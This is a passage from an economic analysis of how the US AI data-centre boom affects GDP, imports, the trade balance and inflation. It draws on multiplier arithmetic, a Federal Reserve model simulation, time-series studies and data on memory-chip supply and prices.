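Epoch AI uses Nvidia's US-booked operating profit as a stand-in for the missing margin and gets about $30 billion a quarter in 2025. Because that profit was growing fast, measured GDP growth over the year to mid-2026 was about 0.3 percentage points too low. Goldman's "true" and measured contributions for 2026 differ by a similar amount, 0.2 points. Goldman attributed the gap to a different error, the omission of chips from investment, but it started from company revenues, so adding the two estimates would probably double-count part of the shortfall.

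Under the international guidelines, Nvidia's margin would count as a goods export, and the 2025 deficit would have been about $120 billion smaller with no change in what anyone bought or sold. Most of that margin is new since 2023, so perhaps half of the $194 billion widening that Waugh attributes to AI is American income that the statistics omit.

μ depends on how much of the price of American equipment goes to American designers. Companies' investment in computers ran at $325 billion a year in late 2025. Nvidia's margin was 37 percent of that spending if all of its $120 billion came from servers bound for American data centres, and 18 percent if half did. Nobody outside Nvidia knows the split. The share for a campus full of Nvidia racks is probably near the top of that range, because the $325 billion also includes many office computers.

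Some of the spending on things other than computing equipment also goes to imports, though the calculation so far assumes that all of it is American. Half of Waugh's AI-related imports are not computers, and Mexico is a major source of electrical, cooling and networking products. Customs records don't show how many of these products end up in data centres. If a quarter of the $2.6 billion spent on the facility and power at Van Nieuwerburgh's campus is foreign, μ rises from 0.61 to 0.69. Subtracting the American design margin then lowers μ to between 0.44 and 0.57.

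| Basis for μ | μ for the campus | GDP per dollar, k = 1.82 |
|---|---|---|
| Customs value | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Foreign value added, design profit respent like wages | 0.44–0.57 | 0.78–1.02 |
| Foreign value added, design profit not respent | 0.44–0.57 | 0.68–0.81 |

The customs figure is the right one to compare with official GDP, which omits most of the design margin. A μ of about 0.5 is a better estimate for actual American production, but the multiplier shouldn't apply to all of the domestic half. One more server order gives a building crew more work but gives Nvidia's engineers almost none, because they have already designed the chip, and GDP counted that cost as research investment at the time. The extra money is nearly all profit. The Israeli economist Benjamin Bental made a similar point to Globes about Nvidia's exports from Israel, calling them "a product that falls on us from the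 sky", unrelated to local employment. Companies and shareholders spend less of this income than electricians spend of theirs, and they spend it more slowly, so the bottom row of the table is more accurate than the middle one.

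## Model simulations and time-series estimates of the whole effect

An estimate based only on an import share and a textbook multiplier k omits the Federal Reserve's response, the movement of electricians from housebuilding to data centres, and spending by shareholders who feel richer. Economists can include these effects by simulating the boom in a model of the whole economy, or by measuring what happened to output and trade in earlier investment booms.

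### Furman's simulation

Furman's November 2026 simulation uses FRB/US, a model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. It has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets, about 60 of which economists estimated from decades of data. In *The FRB/US Model*, Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider (2014) describe it as one of several models the staff consult.

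Anthropic's AI model Claude ran the simulation under Furman's direction. The method first adds a correction to every equation so that the model reproduces the economy's actual history quarter by quarter. Furman then changed one input, data-centre spending, and solved the model again. All the other shocks of those years stayed the same, so the gap between the two paths is the simulated effect of the spending.

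That input is spending above the 2015–2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumes imports make up 75 percent of it, with import shares of about 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction. An average of 75 percent implies that construction is less than a fifth of the spending. At Van Nieuwerburgh's training campus, the facility and power supply make up nearly a third of the spending, which is the main reason the campus had a lower import content. Furman thinks the trade data suggest that the import share is, if anything, above 75 percent.

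By the third quarter of 2026 the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage point. Furman also projected the effects to the end of 2028. If spending stays at 1.6 percent of GDP, the level he expects for late 2026, GDP ends up 0.45 percent higher and unemployment 0.25 points lower. If spending instead rises by another 0.5 percent of GDP each year, the effects are 0.7 percent and 0.35 points.

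The table converts these results into the terms of the simple model. "Domestic part" is a quarter of the spending, and the implied multiplier is the rise in GDP divided by the domestic part.

| Case | Spending above trend, % of GDP | Domestic part | Rise in GDP, % | Effect per dollar | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula, third quarter of 2026 | 1.3 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 1.82 |
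| Furman, third quarter of 2026 | 1.3 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.9 |
| Furman, end of 2028, spending steady | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| Furman, end of 2028, spending growing | 2.6 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 1.1 |

Furman rounds his results, so the 0.9 could be anything from about 0.8 to 1.1, which is well below 1.82.

### Why the multiplier is so low

The textbook formula can't produce 0.9, because k is at least 1 with plausible inputs. A figure below 1 means that the boom reduced spending elsewhere in the economy, as with the low estimates for government spending.

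In FRB/US it does so mostly through interest rates. The economy was already at what the Fed regards as full employment, with inflation above target. Furman assumes that the Fed follows an "inertial" rule, under which it gradually raises its policy rate when output exceeds its sustainable level or inflation picks up. In the Fed's standard version, the rate moves 15 percent of the way to its target each quarter, and that target rises by one point for every extra point of output above the sustainable level. Higher rates then hold back housing and other investment that depends on borrowing.

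In another of Furman's simulations, the 2017 tax cuts had raised GDP by about 1.6 percent by 2025 under the Fed's actual interest rates. Under the inertial rule, rates would have been about half a point higher and the gain at most 0.7 percent. If the rule removed a similar share of the data-centre effect, it would account for nearly all of the gap between 0.59 and 0.3.

That is probably too simple, because the Fed had eight years to react to the tax cuts and only about two to react to the data centres. Some of the gap comes from delay. Households take time to respend what they earn, and spending on data centres was still climbing in late 2026, so the later rounds of spending had not fully happened yet. This would explain why the implied multiplier rises from 0.9 to 1.1 by 2028, even though the Fed has had longer to respond. The electrician who spends 80 cents of every after-tax dollar also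 spends faster than most real households.

In the simulation, full employment matters mainly because it makes a Fed response likely. FRB/US is nearly symmetric, so a boom and a slump of the same size have roughly opposite effects, and it does not model shortages of particular workers, such as electricians. In Furman's replay of 2009, when the Fed had no reason to raise rates, a second stimulus of the same size adds 1.4 percent to GDP at its peak.

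Furman cautions that FRB/US tends to give small responses, partly because it captures real offsets and partly because economists estimated it on data from calm periods. It also handles supply chains and shocks to several industries badly. A shortage of builders would make the true multiplier lower than the model's estimate. Inflation barely reacts to economic activity in FRB/US, and if it reacts more strongly in reality, the Fed would raise rates further, which would also lower the multiplier. If the model understates how much household spending responds, the true multiplier would be higher.

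In the data-centre simulation, people form expectations from past patterns in the data, without looking ahead to what AI might do. When Furman assumed that people had foresight in the 2009 replay, the peak effect rose from 1.4 to 1.8 percent. Foresight might raise the data-centre result by a similar proportion, though people who foresaw higher interest rates might spend less.

The import share matters at least as much as any of this. If Furman's result is scaled in proportion to the domestic part of the spending, an import share of 90 percent would cut the GDP effect from 0.3 to 0.12 percent, and a share of 60 percent would raise it to nearly 0.5 percent.

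### One multiplier or two

The calculation so far subtracts imports from investment and applies a single multiplier to the difference. Menzie Chinn thinks investment and imports may need separate multipliers. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), he writes that if the two multipliers are about equal, the end of the boom would have little net effect on GDP, because investment and imports would fall together. Three weeks later, he suggested in Econbrowser that the import multiplier may be small because the imports have few domestic substitutes.

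The remark about substitutes is partly right, because imported AI servers displace hardly any American ones. When Americans switch from a domestic car to a foreign one, by contrast, a domestic carmaker loses a sale, and the loss spreads through later rounds of spending. But applying a small multiplier to the imports and a large one to the investment would be a mistake, because the purchase of an imported server is counted in both. Adding $90 for $100 of investment while subtracting only $34 for $75 of imports would count income that Americans never received.

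Separate multipliers make more sense for the domestic part, since construction workers spend their wages sooner than shareholders spend a chip designer's profit. This fits Chinn's view that AI capital spending has small multipliers, except for the construction of data centres and power stations. For Furman's purposes, FRB/US has a single category of domestically produced investment, so the 0.9 is an average over types of spending that probably have quite different effects.

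### What the boom displaced

Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) summarises work by Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle, who looked for crowding out more directly. They put AI investment in 2026 at about $600 billion. Some of it replaces other technology spending, as when a company cuts its budget for other software to pay for AI services. That hardly changes GDP, because the money moves from one supplier to another.

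They also found that data centres draw crews and equipment away from other building work. Gross margins on data-centre construction are more than twice those on non-technology projects, so contractors have a strong incentive to switch. Heavy borrowing by the hyperscalers has raised other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points, which may have reduced their investment by $10 billion, or 0.03 percent of GDP. Rindels and Mericle conclude that people exaggerate both AI's contribution to growth and the activity it displaces.

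The $10 billion is much smaller than the roughly $90 billion annual gap between the textbook formula and Furman's simulation, but it covers only the extra interest that companies pay because AI firms issue so much debt. It leaves out the Fed's rate increases and the competition for builders.

Raw investment figures look much worse. Furman reports that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Over the past year, real spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell 13 percent, with factories down 22 percent. The fall in investment, 0.7 percent of GDP, is about twice the domestic part of the AI boom, so the boom didn't use enough American labour and materials to displace that much. Factory building had also reached an unusual peak with the help of subsidies for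 chip plants, and would probably have fallen anyway.

The causation may partly run the other way, with weak housing making room for data centres. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, investment in data centres pushes interest rates up, but lower housing investment offsets this for now. If housing recovers while the boom continues, the two would compete for the same savings and electricians, and crowding out would grow.

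In *AI and the global economy*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) at the Bank for International Settlements compare countries that score high and low on an index of AI preparedness. Business investment has grown faster in the high-scoring countries since late 2023, and total investment is also higher there as a share of GDP. They infer that the growth in business investment did not crowd out housing or public projects. This is weak evidence for the United States, because the index measures how well a country could adopt AI rather than how many data centres it is building. Total investment may also have been a higher share of GDP in the high-scoring countries before the boom.

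### Spending out of share-price gains

Furman ran the simulation again with the rise in AI share prices included, which he treated as investors expecting higher earnings. The effect on GDP doubled to about 0.6 percent, so by this estimate share prices have raised GDP as much as the data centres have. Unemployment was 0.3 points lower, and the Fed's policy rate was about 0.35 points higher.

Economists call the extra consumption a wealth effect. It falls outside the multiplier, which tracks income as it passes from one producer to the next. The electrician pays for a restaurant meal out of wages for wiring a server hall, whereas a retired teacher whose savings include Nvidia shares can book a holiday because the shares went up, although nobody produced anything to cause the gain.

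The ordinary multiplier applies to the domestic part of what shareholders spend from their gains. Suppose they spend 2.7 cents of each extra dollar of wealth. A gain of $1 trillion then leads to $27 billion of consumption. If a quarter of that goes to imports, American producers receive about $20 billion, which raises GDP by $37 billion with the textbook multiplier and by about $18 billion with Furman's implied 0.9. A dollar of share gains therefore raises GDP far less than a dollar of capital spending, but the gains total many trillions of dollars. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

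The 2.7 cents is Chinn's reading of a Banque de France study, *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (Bigot and Espic, 2026). The study estimates an error-correction model on quarterly data for 1990–2019. The model relates consumption to income and wealth in the long run, and when consumption departs from its long-run level, part of the gap closes each quarter. In the short run, consumption also depends on income, government transfers, household credit, share prices and unemployment. The long-run relationship separates the wealth of the richest 20 percent of households from everyone else's, because the rich spend a smaller share of each extra dollar.

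They attribute about half of the 2.1 percent rise in American consumption in 2025 to wealth. Richer households feel able to spend more over their lifetimes, can borrow more easily and need to save less for emergencies. The effect is larger in the United States than in France partly because shares make up nearly 40 percent of American household wealth, compared with 15 percent in France.

A correlation between share prices and spending overstates the wealth effect if good news about the economy causes both. People who expect a raise may spend more at the same time as investors bid up shares. Bigot and Espic control for current income and unemployment, but not for what households expect to earn.

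Other estimates for the AI boom differ in which share gains they include and in what they subtract:

| Source | Share gains considered | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | AI share gains | GDP 0.3% higher by the third quarter of 2026 |
| Pantheon Macroeconomics | $3.8 trillion on seven technology stocks in 2025 | Consumption up 0.4 points in the fourth quarter of 2025, adding 0.3 points to GDP growth |
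| Byron Gangnes, University of Hawaiʻi | AI-related gains since late 2022 | $255–509 billion of extra consumer spending |

Pantheon, a forecasting firm whose figures appear in Fortune (2026), seems to have just multiplied 0.4 by consumption's share of GDP, which leaves out both imports and the Fed. UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) reports Gangnes's range of 0.8 to 1.6 percent of GDP. Subtracting a quarter for imports and applying a multiplier of 0.9 lowers that range to 0.5–1.1 percent. Even the low end exceeds Furman's 0.3. The most likely reason is that Gangnes attributes more of the stock-market gain to AI or assumes that households spend more of it.

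Gangnes also estimates that without AI investment and the share gains, growth over the past year would have been lower by just over half a percentage point to just over one point. Furman's 0.6 percent is the total effect on the level of GDP since mid-2024, so his implied effect on growth over the past year is smaller, unless nearly all of the total came in that year. Both think the economy would have avoided a recession without the boom.

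The same arithmetic implies that consumption would fall if the share gains vanished. Chinn considers a loss of $3 trillion in stock-market value, which at 2.7 cents per dollar would cut consumption by about $81 billion, or a quarter of a percent of GDP. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, uses 2 cents and a loss of $10 trillion, and gets a cut of about 0.65 percent of GDP. Neither cut would amount to a recession by itself. In Furman's model, the end of both the data-centre boom and the share gains would take about half a percentage point off growth in the next year and a quarter point in the year after. Gangnes is more worried, because a sharp fall in share prices could also lead companies to cancel investment.

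### Inferring the payoff from the spending

Share prices and capital budgets both depend on what investors expect AI to earn. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, try to infer those expectations from the budgets. They start from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022 and is forecast to reach about $755 billion in 2026.

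Wachter and Wachter argue that a sensible company invests until the last dollar just earns its cost. In the simplest version of their model, the capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity. Working backwards from planned spending, they conclude that AI-sector productivity must rise about 2.7-fold for the investment to pay. That single jump adds 5 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. If further jumps follow, the increase could reach 58 points.

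Even the 5 points are more than ten times the gain Furman projects for the end of 2028 if spending holds steady. The two estimates hardly conflict, because Furman leaves out what the data centres will produce, and Wachter and Wachter leave out the demand for builders and servers during construction. Their model is also an "open economy" in a different sense, because global investors supply capital at a fixed required return. A boom in AI investment therefore does not make borrowing more expensive for others, and the model leaves out import leakage.

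The inference depends on the companies being right, and companies have overbuilt before. Large budgets show what Amazon and Meta would need to believe for the spending to make sense. A hyperscaler might also build because it fears losing its market to a rival, without expecting the average project to be profitable.

### What earlier technology booms did to trade and output

Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff's July 2026 study uses past data instead of a simulation. It begins with import shares for high-tech equipment, both gross and net of exports. According to the Federal Reserve's *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account, Accessible Data*, the gross share stayed around 70 percent from 2010 to 2019 and then rose to almost 100 percent by 2025. The net share rose from about 30 to 60 percent. For all equipment, the gross share rose from about 60 to nearly 70 percent, and the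 net share rose from zero in 2010 to 30 percent.

If the import share of the equipment in Furman's simulation were 60 percent rather than almost 100 percent, the domestic part of the spending would nearly double. But the 60 percent figure covers high-tech equipment, a broad category, and the net import share of computers, which dominate AI spending, is close to 100 percent.

Fiori and colleagues then estimated a structural vector autoregression (structural VAR) on quarterly data for 1993–2019. A vector autoregression uses regressions to predict each variable from the recent values of all the variables. Their five variables are output, the price of capital goods relative to consumption goods, labour productivity, import prices and the current account. Each quarter's prediction errors mix the effects of several causes, and the "structural" step uses an assumption from economic theory to separate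 them.

Fiori and colleagues assume that only an "investment-specific technology shock" can permanently change the relative price of capital goods. An example is a new generation of chips that makes computing cheaper, but only for companies that buy the new machines. A "neutral" shock permanently raises labour productivity without changing that relative price. They concentrate on investment-specific shocks, which account for about 60 percent of the variation in the current account and which they think resemble the present stage of the AI boom.

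After a shock of typical size (one standard deviation), investment rises by about 2 percent over the first year. The other responses, with the quarters in which the 84 percent confidence band excludes zero, are:

| Variable | Response | Band excludes zero |
|---|---|---|
| Relative price of capital goods | Falls by about 0.5% | Throughout |
| Output per person | Rises by about 0.4% after seven quarters, then fades to 0.2% | Quarters 4 to 8 only |
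| Current account | Worsens by about 0.2% of GDP for over a year, then recovers | Quarters 1 to 5 only |
| Import prices | Rise by about 1% within the first year and stay up | Throughout |

Fiori and colleagues describe the worsening of the current account as roughly 10 percent of the average deficit. They put that average at 3 percent of GDP, so a worsening of 0.2 percent of GDP is closer to 7 percent of it.

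We can't use Fiori and colleagues' results to work out how much of the rise in output comes from demand, because the shock they study also makes the economy more productive. They find that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given labour and capital, rises by about half a percent, which alone could account for the whole 0.4 percent rise in output. Private investment is about 17 percent of GDP, so a 2 percent increase equals about 0.3 percent of GDP. Dividing the rise in output by this amount gives a ratio above 1 before any allowance for imports, but it would be wrong to call that ratio a multiplier, because it includes the effect of higher productivity.

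It is more useful for trade. The current account worsens by about 0.2 percent of GDP when investment rises by about 0.3 percent of GDP, so the larger deficit equals roughly two-thirds of the extra investment. That share is close to the import content of a data-centre campus, even though it comes from earlier booms and a different method.

To measure effects abroad, Fiori and colleagues regressed each country's GDP and inflation on the American shocks, controlling for the previous four quarters of its own GDP and inflation. GDP rose within a year in all six countries, by less than 0.8 percent in each. The responses were largest in Mexico and the technology exporters of East Asia, and more modest in Canada, although Canada trades heavily with the United States. Inflation clearly rose only in Taiwan, by a little over 0.2 points. Stronger growth abroad should eventually raise American exports,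 which is the foreign repercussion in the two-country model. Fiori and colleagues expect this to happen slowly because the United States mainly imports equipment and exports services.

A sample that ends in 2019 can show the direction of these effects, because it includes the technology boom of the late 1990s, but it is a poor guide to their size in the current boom. Companies imported a smaller share of their high-tech equipment then than they do now. Import prices for computers fell about 4 percent a year between 2000 and 2019 but rose about 1.5 percent a year in 2024–25. Consumer prices rose faster than that, so computers still became relatively cheaper, but much more slowly than in the sample period. The sample also covers only 27 years and contains few booms, which makes it hard to distinguish a permanent change in prices from a long-lasting one.

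The current boom is also about four times as large as the typical shock in the sample. Scaled up proportionally, the estimates imply that it should have worsened the current account by roughly 0.8 percent of GDP. Furman finds that the AI part of the trade deficit has surged, but the rest has shrunk and the overall balance is roughly unchanged. Tariffs and weak investment elsewhere probably explain much of that, and the estimates cannot account for either.

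## When a few foreign firms supply the chips

The textbook multiplier assumes that American companies can buy as much foreign hardware as they like at the going price. Furman's model, which handles supply chains badly, is not much more realistic on this point. The assumption did little harm in 2024, but by late 2026 it was plainly wrong. Econbrowser's *October Import Prices Up* (2026) reports that the price of imported semiconductors rose about 39 percent (33 log points) between January and October. The dollar was rising at the time, which should have made imports cheaper.

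When prices rise this fast, part of each dollar of AI capital spending buys no extra servers, so it creates no extra work for the electricians who install them.

### Who makes the parts

ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on the most advanced chips, and it ships a few dozen of them a year. TSMC uses them to make nearly all the leading AI processors, including those Google and Amazon design for themselves. The market-research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of the world's contract chipmaking at about 70 percent in 2025. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory on a single base.

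That memory is high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked DRAM chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and Soto and colleagues describe it as becoming a binding constraint as AI models grow. A server needs all of these parts, so the scarcest one limits how many servers anyone can build.

The suppliers also depend on their customers. The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026), citing a Bank of Korea study, reports that South Korea's chip exports reached $56.4 billion in October 2026, almost half of the country's total exports. Four memory-related products account for 77 percent of the rise in Korean exports between 2023 and the year to June 2026. Much of the memory goes to American companies by way of Taiwan, and the Bank of Korea lists a cut in those companies' capital spending among the main risks to Korea.

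### Where the next dollar goes

Dividing a year's imports by that year's spending gives the average import content. The multiplier depends on the import content of the next dollar spent, which can be quite different when nobody in the United States makes a substitute. The table values imports at customs prices and uses the textbook k of 1.82. The first row uses Furman's 10 percent import share for construction, and the second uses the 0.69 calculated earlier for Van Nieuwerburgh's training campus.

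| What an extra $1 billion buys | Import content | Rise in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Construction alone | 0.10 | $1.64 billion |
| Another complete campus | 0.69 | $0.56 billion |
| More racks for existing halls | 0.90 | $0.18 billion |
| The same racks at higher prices | 1.00 | None |

An analyst who assumes an import content of 0.69 for every dollar will therefore overestimate the effect on GDP whenever companies are mostly putting new equipment in existing data halls or paying more for the same equipment. The average import content also drifts upward. If computing equipment for the $8.2 billion campus becomes 20 percent more expensive and the increase all goes abroad, the campus costs $9.3 billion and its import content rises from 0.69 to 0.73, while the American work in it, and so its effect on GDP, stays the same.

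Households' marginal propensity to import, m, also changes, because phones and laptops use the same memory as servers. Apple raised the price of its top MacBook from $1,699 to $1,999 and blamed AI data centres. "We have never seen a component price increase this much, this quickly," it said in a statement quoted in PBS's *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers*. A family that still buys the laptop spends more of the same income on imports and has less left for domestic services such as restaurants.

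Prices of video and information-processing equipment fell 6.5 percent a year between 2015 and 2019 but rose 12.2 percent in the year to July 2026. The Minneapolis Fed's *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived* attributes the reversal mainly to AI demand and estimates that it added 0.4 percentage points to core inflation, which excludes food and energy. Core consumer spending is roughly $20 trillion a year, so households are paying about $80 billion a year more than they would have on the old trend.

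If half of that goes abroad, it works like a $40 billion tax whose proceeds the government never spends. With the electrician's propensities, a dollar taken from households lowers GDP by $1.09, so GDP would fall by about $44 billion, or a little over 0.1 percent. That would cancel more than a third of the 0.3 percent gain in Furman's simulation, which changes only data-centre spending. The half is a guess, and the category seems to include software, much of it American. Part of the measured rise in software prices may also reflect better quality. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun 2026), a Richmond Fed note, explains that the consumer price measure does not adjust software for quality, so new AI features can look like pure inflation.

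Google and Amazon, two of the largest chip buyers, already use processors of their own design in place of some of Nvidia's. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000, so a company that designs an equivalent chip and pays the factory directly saves up to $30,000, minus its design costs. But Nvidia's profit was already American income, so the substitution moves profit from one American company to another. The foreign manufacturing stays in the same TSMC plants, with memory from the same three firms. American output rises only if the buyer spends the savings on something with more domestic content, such as another building.

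Replacing TSMC would change μ much more. Samsung and Intel both offer to make advanced chips for other companies, and both have plants in the United States. But engineers have to rework a design for each manufacturer's process, which usually takes more than a year. So over the few quarters in which economists normally measure a multiplier, the import content of the hardware is nearly fixed at close to 1.

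### More money, the same number of chips

Suppose the world's factories can deliver only a fixed number of racks this year, and American companies raise their hardware budget from $100 billion to $120 billion. They get the same racks and pay 20 percent more for them. Investment and imports both rise by $20 billion in current dollars, but neither changes after adjusting for prices. The suppliers earn an extra $20 billion in profit, and American output doesn't change. The simple model, with 90 percent import content, would have predicted a $3.6 billion gain in output.

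Real factories can usually make a little more. Economists describe how much with the elasticity of supply, ε, the percentage by which sellers raise their volume when the price goes up by 1 percent. Spending is price times volume, so each 1 percent on the price goes with roughly (1 + ε) percent more spending, and

Share of extra spending that buys more volume = ε / (1 + ε)

If ε, the price elasticity of hardware supply, is zero, extra spending raises the price without buying any more hardware. If ε is 1, half of the extra spending buys more hardware and half goes to higher prices. The simple model assumes that ε is infinite, so all of the extra spending buys hardware at an unchanged price.

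Korean data give a rough estimate of ε for memory chips. The value of chip exports in October 2026 was 3.6 times its level a year earlier. The export volume of computers, electronics and optical devices, the category that includes memory chips, rose 51.2 percent (Xinhua, *S. Korea's export volume surges at record pace in October*, 2026). If chip volumes grew at that pace, the average price rose about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, volume then accounts for about a third of the growth in value and price for the rest, so ε is about 0.5. The true response to price is probably weaker, since some of the new output came from plants that the companies had begun to build or equip before prices jumped.

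Prices of individual products rose even faster. DRAM export prices rose 31.6 percent in January alone (Financial News, 2026). In May, DRAM rose another 7.6 percent and flash memory, which stores data, rose 19.5 percent (SBS Star, *Semiconductor Demand Drives Export Prices Up for 11th Consecutive Month*, 2026). A standard DRAM chip for personal computers cost $1.65 in April 2025 and $27.50 in October 2026, nearly 17 times as much, according to a Korean news report (Kwon, *수출 42.7%가 반도체…AI가 끌고 가격이 밀었다*, 2026). That chip is an older type, and its price rise exaggerates the general trend. Kim Yang-paeng, a researcher at a Korean industrial institute quoted by Kwon, judges that higher prices raised exports more than higher volumes did.

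The increase is just as clear in US import prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Import Price Index by Origin (NAICS): Semiconductor and Other Electronic Component Manufacturing* covers chips and components from Asia's newly industrialised economies, which include South Korea and Taiwan. The index stayed between 89 and 109 from its start in 2012 until the end of 2025. It then rose 48 percent, from 96.9 in November 2025 to 143.8 in October 2026.

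Prices of complete computers have risen more slowly than chip prices, since chips are only part of a computer's cost and buyers often fix prices in advance. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Imports of goods*, the price index for imported computers and parts rose 8 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, mostly in the last three months. Prices have since risen faster. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Import Price Index (End Use): Computers, Peripherals and Semiconductors* rose from 55.0 in June to 61.1 in October, or 11 percent in four months. Fiori and colleagues estimate that these goods make up about 16 percent of American goods imports, so an 11 percent price rise adds nearly 2 percent to the goods import bill if volumes stay the same.

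### Where the extra money ends up

Company accounts show that little of the higher price pays for extra work. Kwon reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won, or 72.4 percent of its sales, and SK Hynix made 83.3 trillion won, or 79.7 percent. Their combined profit was about $140 billion, compared with about $210 billion a quarter of American data-centre and computer investment on Furman's broad measure. Only part of that profit came from American data centres, because the two companies also sell to phone makers and to the rest of the world.

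Samsung buys memory chips as well as selling them. Its phone and network business lost 600 billion won in the same quarter, after the average price it paid for smartphone memory rose to 263 percent above the 2025 level.

Across the Korean economy as a whole, real income grew much faster than output. According to KDI figures, real GDP grew 3.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while real gross domestic income, which also reflects how much exports can buy abroad, grew about 16 percent.

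Chip scarcity can also enrich American firms. When TSMC cannot make enough processors, much of the profit goes to Nvidia, which sells them for several times what it pays TSMC. The higher prices hyperscalers pay do not raise American output, but the income stays in the country and shareholders may spend a little of it. Memory is the clearest case of a transfer abroad because two Korean firms make most of it, though Micron's profits are partly American income. The transfer can also affect spending through the stock market. Semafor's *AI investment increasingly shapes global economy* (2026) reports that the three largest memory makers had gained value by June 2026, while shares in seven of the largest American technology companies had fallen 10 percent on rising input costs and worries about data-centre spending. If American households spend more when their shares rise, they presumably spend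 less when chip prices reduce the profits of the companies they own.

Some domestic prices have risen for similar reasons. O'Trakoun finds that American producers' prices for chips and components were 26.0 percent higher in April 2026 than a year before, the largest rise in records going back to 1984. Prices for the switchgear that connects a data centre to the grid were rising at double-digit rates. An American switchgear maker that charges more for the same output earns more income, which its workers and owners can respend, but the first round of spending adds no output to multiply.

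Higher prices can also prompt the Federal Reserve to respond. In their staff paper, Carollo and colleagues conclude that price increases linked to AI, including those for software, have been large enough to boost headline inflation. They expect some prices to rise further for a time as demand outstrips production capacity. Central banks usually ignore a price shock that they expect to pass. But Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, told Axios that AI demand could spread beyond high-end chips before supply catches up, making the shock last longer than the Fed would normally ignore (Brown and Irwin 2026, *SF Fed president*). If the Fed raised interest rates in response, American housebuilders would lose work because of a shortage at Korean memory plants. Furman's simulation probably understates this risk, because he did not include a surge in chip prices.

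Supply does respond in time, and evidence from the early boom supports the view that the shortage will pass. *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper (Korinek and McKelvey 2026), estimates that raw computing capacity grew faster than spending on it in 2024 and 2025. Part of the reason is that each generation of chips does more work per dollar. Growth in Korea's total export volume has also accelerated, from 20.1 percent in July 2026 to 25.9 percent in August, 32.2 percent in September and 43.9 percent in October, according to Xinhua.

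Better chips do not remove the problem for the multiplier, however, because the amount of work for electricians depends on how many racks arrive and how much power they draw, and hardly at all on how fast each one calculates. New memory plants are also slow to open, and an industry source in Kwon's article expects substantial new output at the end of 2027 or early 2028 at the earliest. Manufacturers have reason to be cautious as well, because a plant takes time to reach a reliable yield of working chips, and AI spending may have fallen by then. Kim Tae-gon, an engineering professor at Korea University, told Kwon that they cannot expand just because sales are good, but cannot risk not expanding either.

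### When the racks don't arrive

Imported AI servers and the domestic work of wiring, cooling and powering them are complements, so companies buy more of both or less of both. The textbook model's reasoning about imports therefore fails badly for AI servers. In that model, imports lower GDP because households spend money on foreign goods instead of domestic ones, and cutting imports raises GDP if everything else stays constant.

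Suppose every $75 of imported hardware needs $25 of American construction and installation, and a shortage stops $10 billion of hardware from reaching the country. Domestic spending falls by a third of that, or $3.3 billion. With a multiplier of k = 1.82, GDP falls by about $6 billion, whereas the textbook model predicts a rise.

| What buyers do without $10 billion of hardware | Change in spending on American production | Change in GDP |
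|---|---|---|
| Spend the money on American goods | +$10 billion | +$18.2 billion |
| Keep the money and carry on building | None | None |
| Cut building in proportion | −$3.3 billion | −$6.1 billion |

The simple model assumes the top row when it treats lower imports as a gain. In general, the loss per dollar of missing hardware is (1 − μ)k/μ, which is larger when the project contains more domestic work. For a campus with an import content of 0.69, losing $10 billion of imports would lower GDP by about $8 billion. With the multiplier of 0.9 that Furman's results imply, the loss in the $75-and-$25 example would be only $3 billion.

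Higher hardware prices can do similar damage. Suppose a company has a fixed budget of $100 billion and spends $75 billion on hardware and $25 billion on domestic work. If hardware prices rise by 20 percent, the same mix of hardware and work costs 15 percent more, so the budget buys 13 percent less of it. Domestic work falls to $21.7 billion, and GDP falls by about $5.9 billion. So far the hyperscalers have mostly increased their budgets instead. Kwon cites a forecast that nine large technology companies will spend $957 billion on AI in 2026, up from $465 billion in 2025. But budgets cannot double every year, and once they stop growing, further price rises will reduce the number of buildings.

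The best evidence that imported parts and domestic work can be this closely tied comes from the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, which cut off shipments of parts from Japan. The American plants of Japanese companies could not replace those parts, and the economists Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar found that the plants' output fell almost one for one with their imports. The disruption lasted months, which makes it a useful comparison for a data centre waiting for memory, which also has few alternatives in the short run.

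Over a longer period, domestic activity depends less on chip deliveries. Owners can keep older chips running. Companies put up the structures first, and crews can finish a building's shell and power supply before any servers arrive, so a shortage this year mainly delays installation. It does more damage if companies then postpone the next round of buildings. In an economy near full employment, many of the released workers would also find other work. The $6 billion is therefore close to the most that GDP would lose, and it fits a slump better than it fits 2026.

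### Tariffs and a weaker dollar

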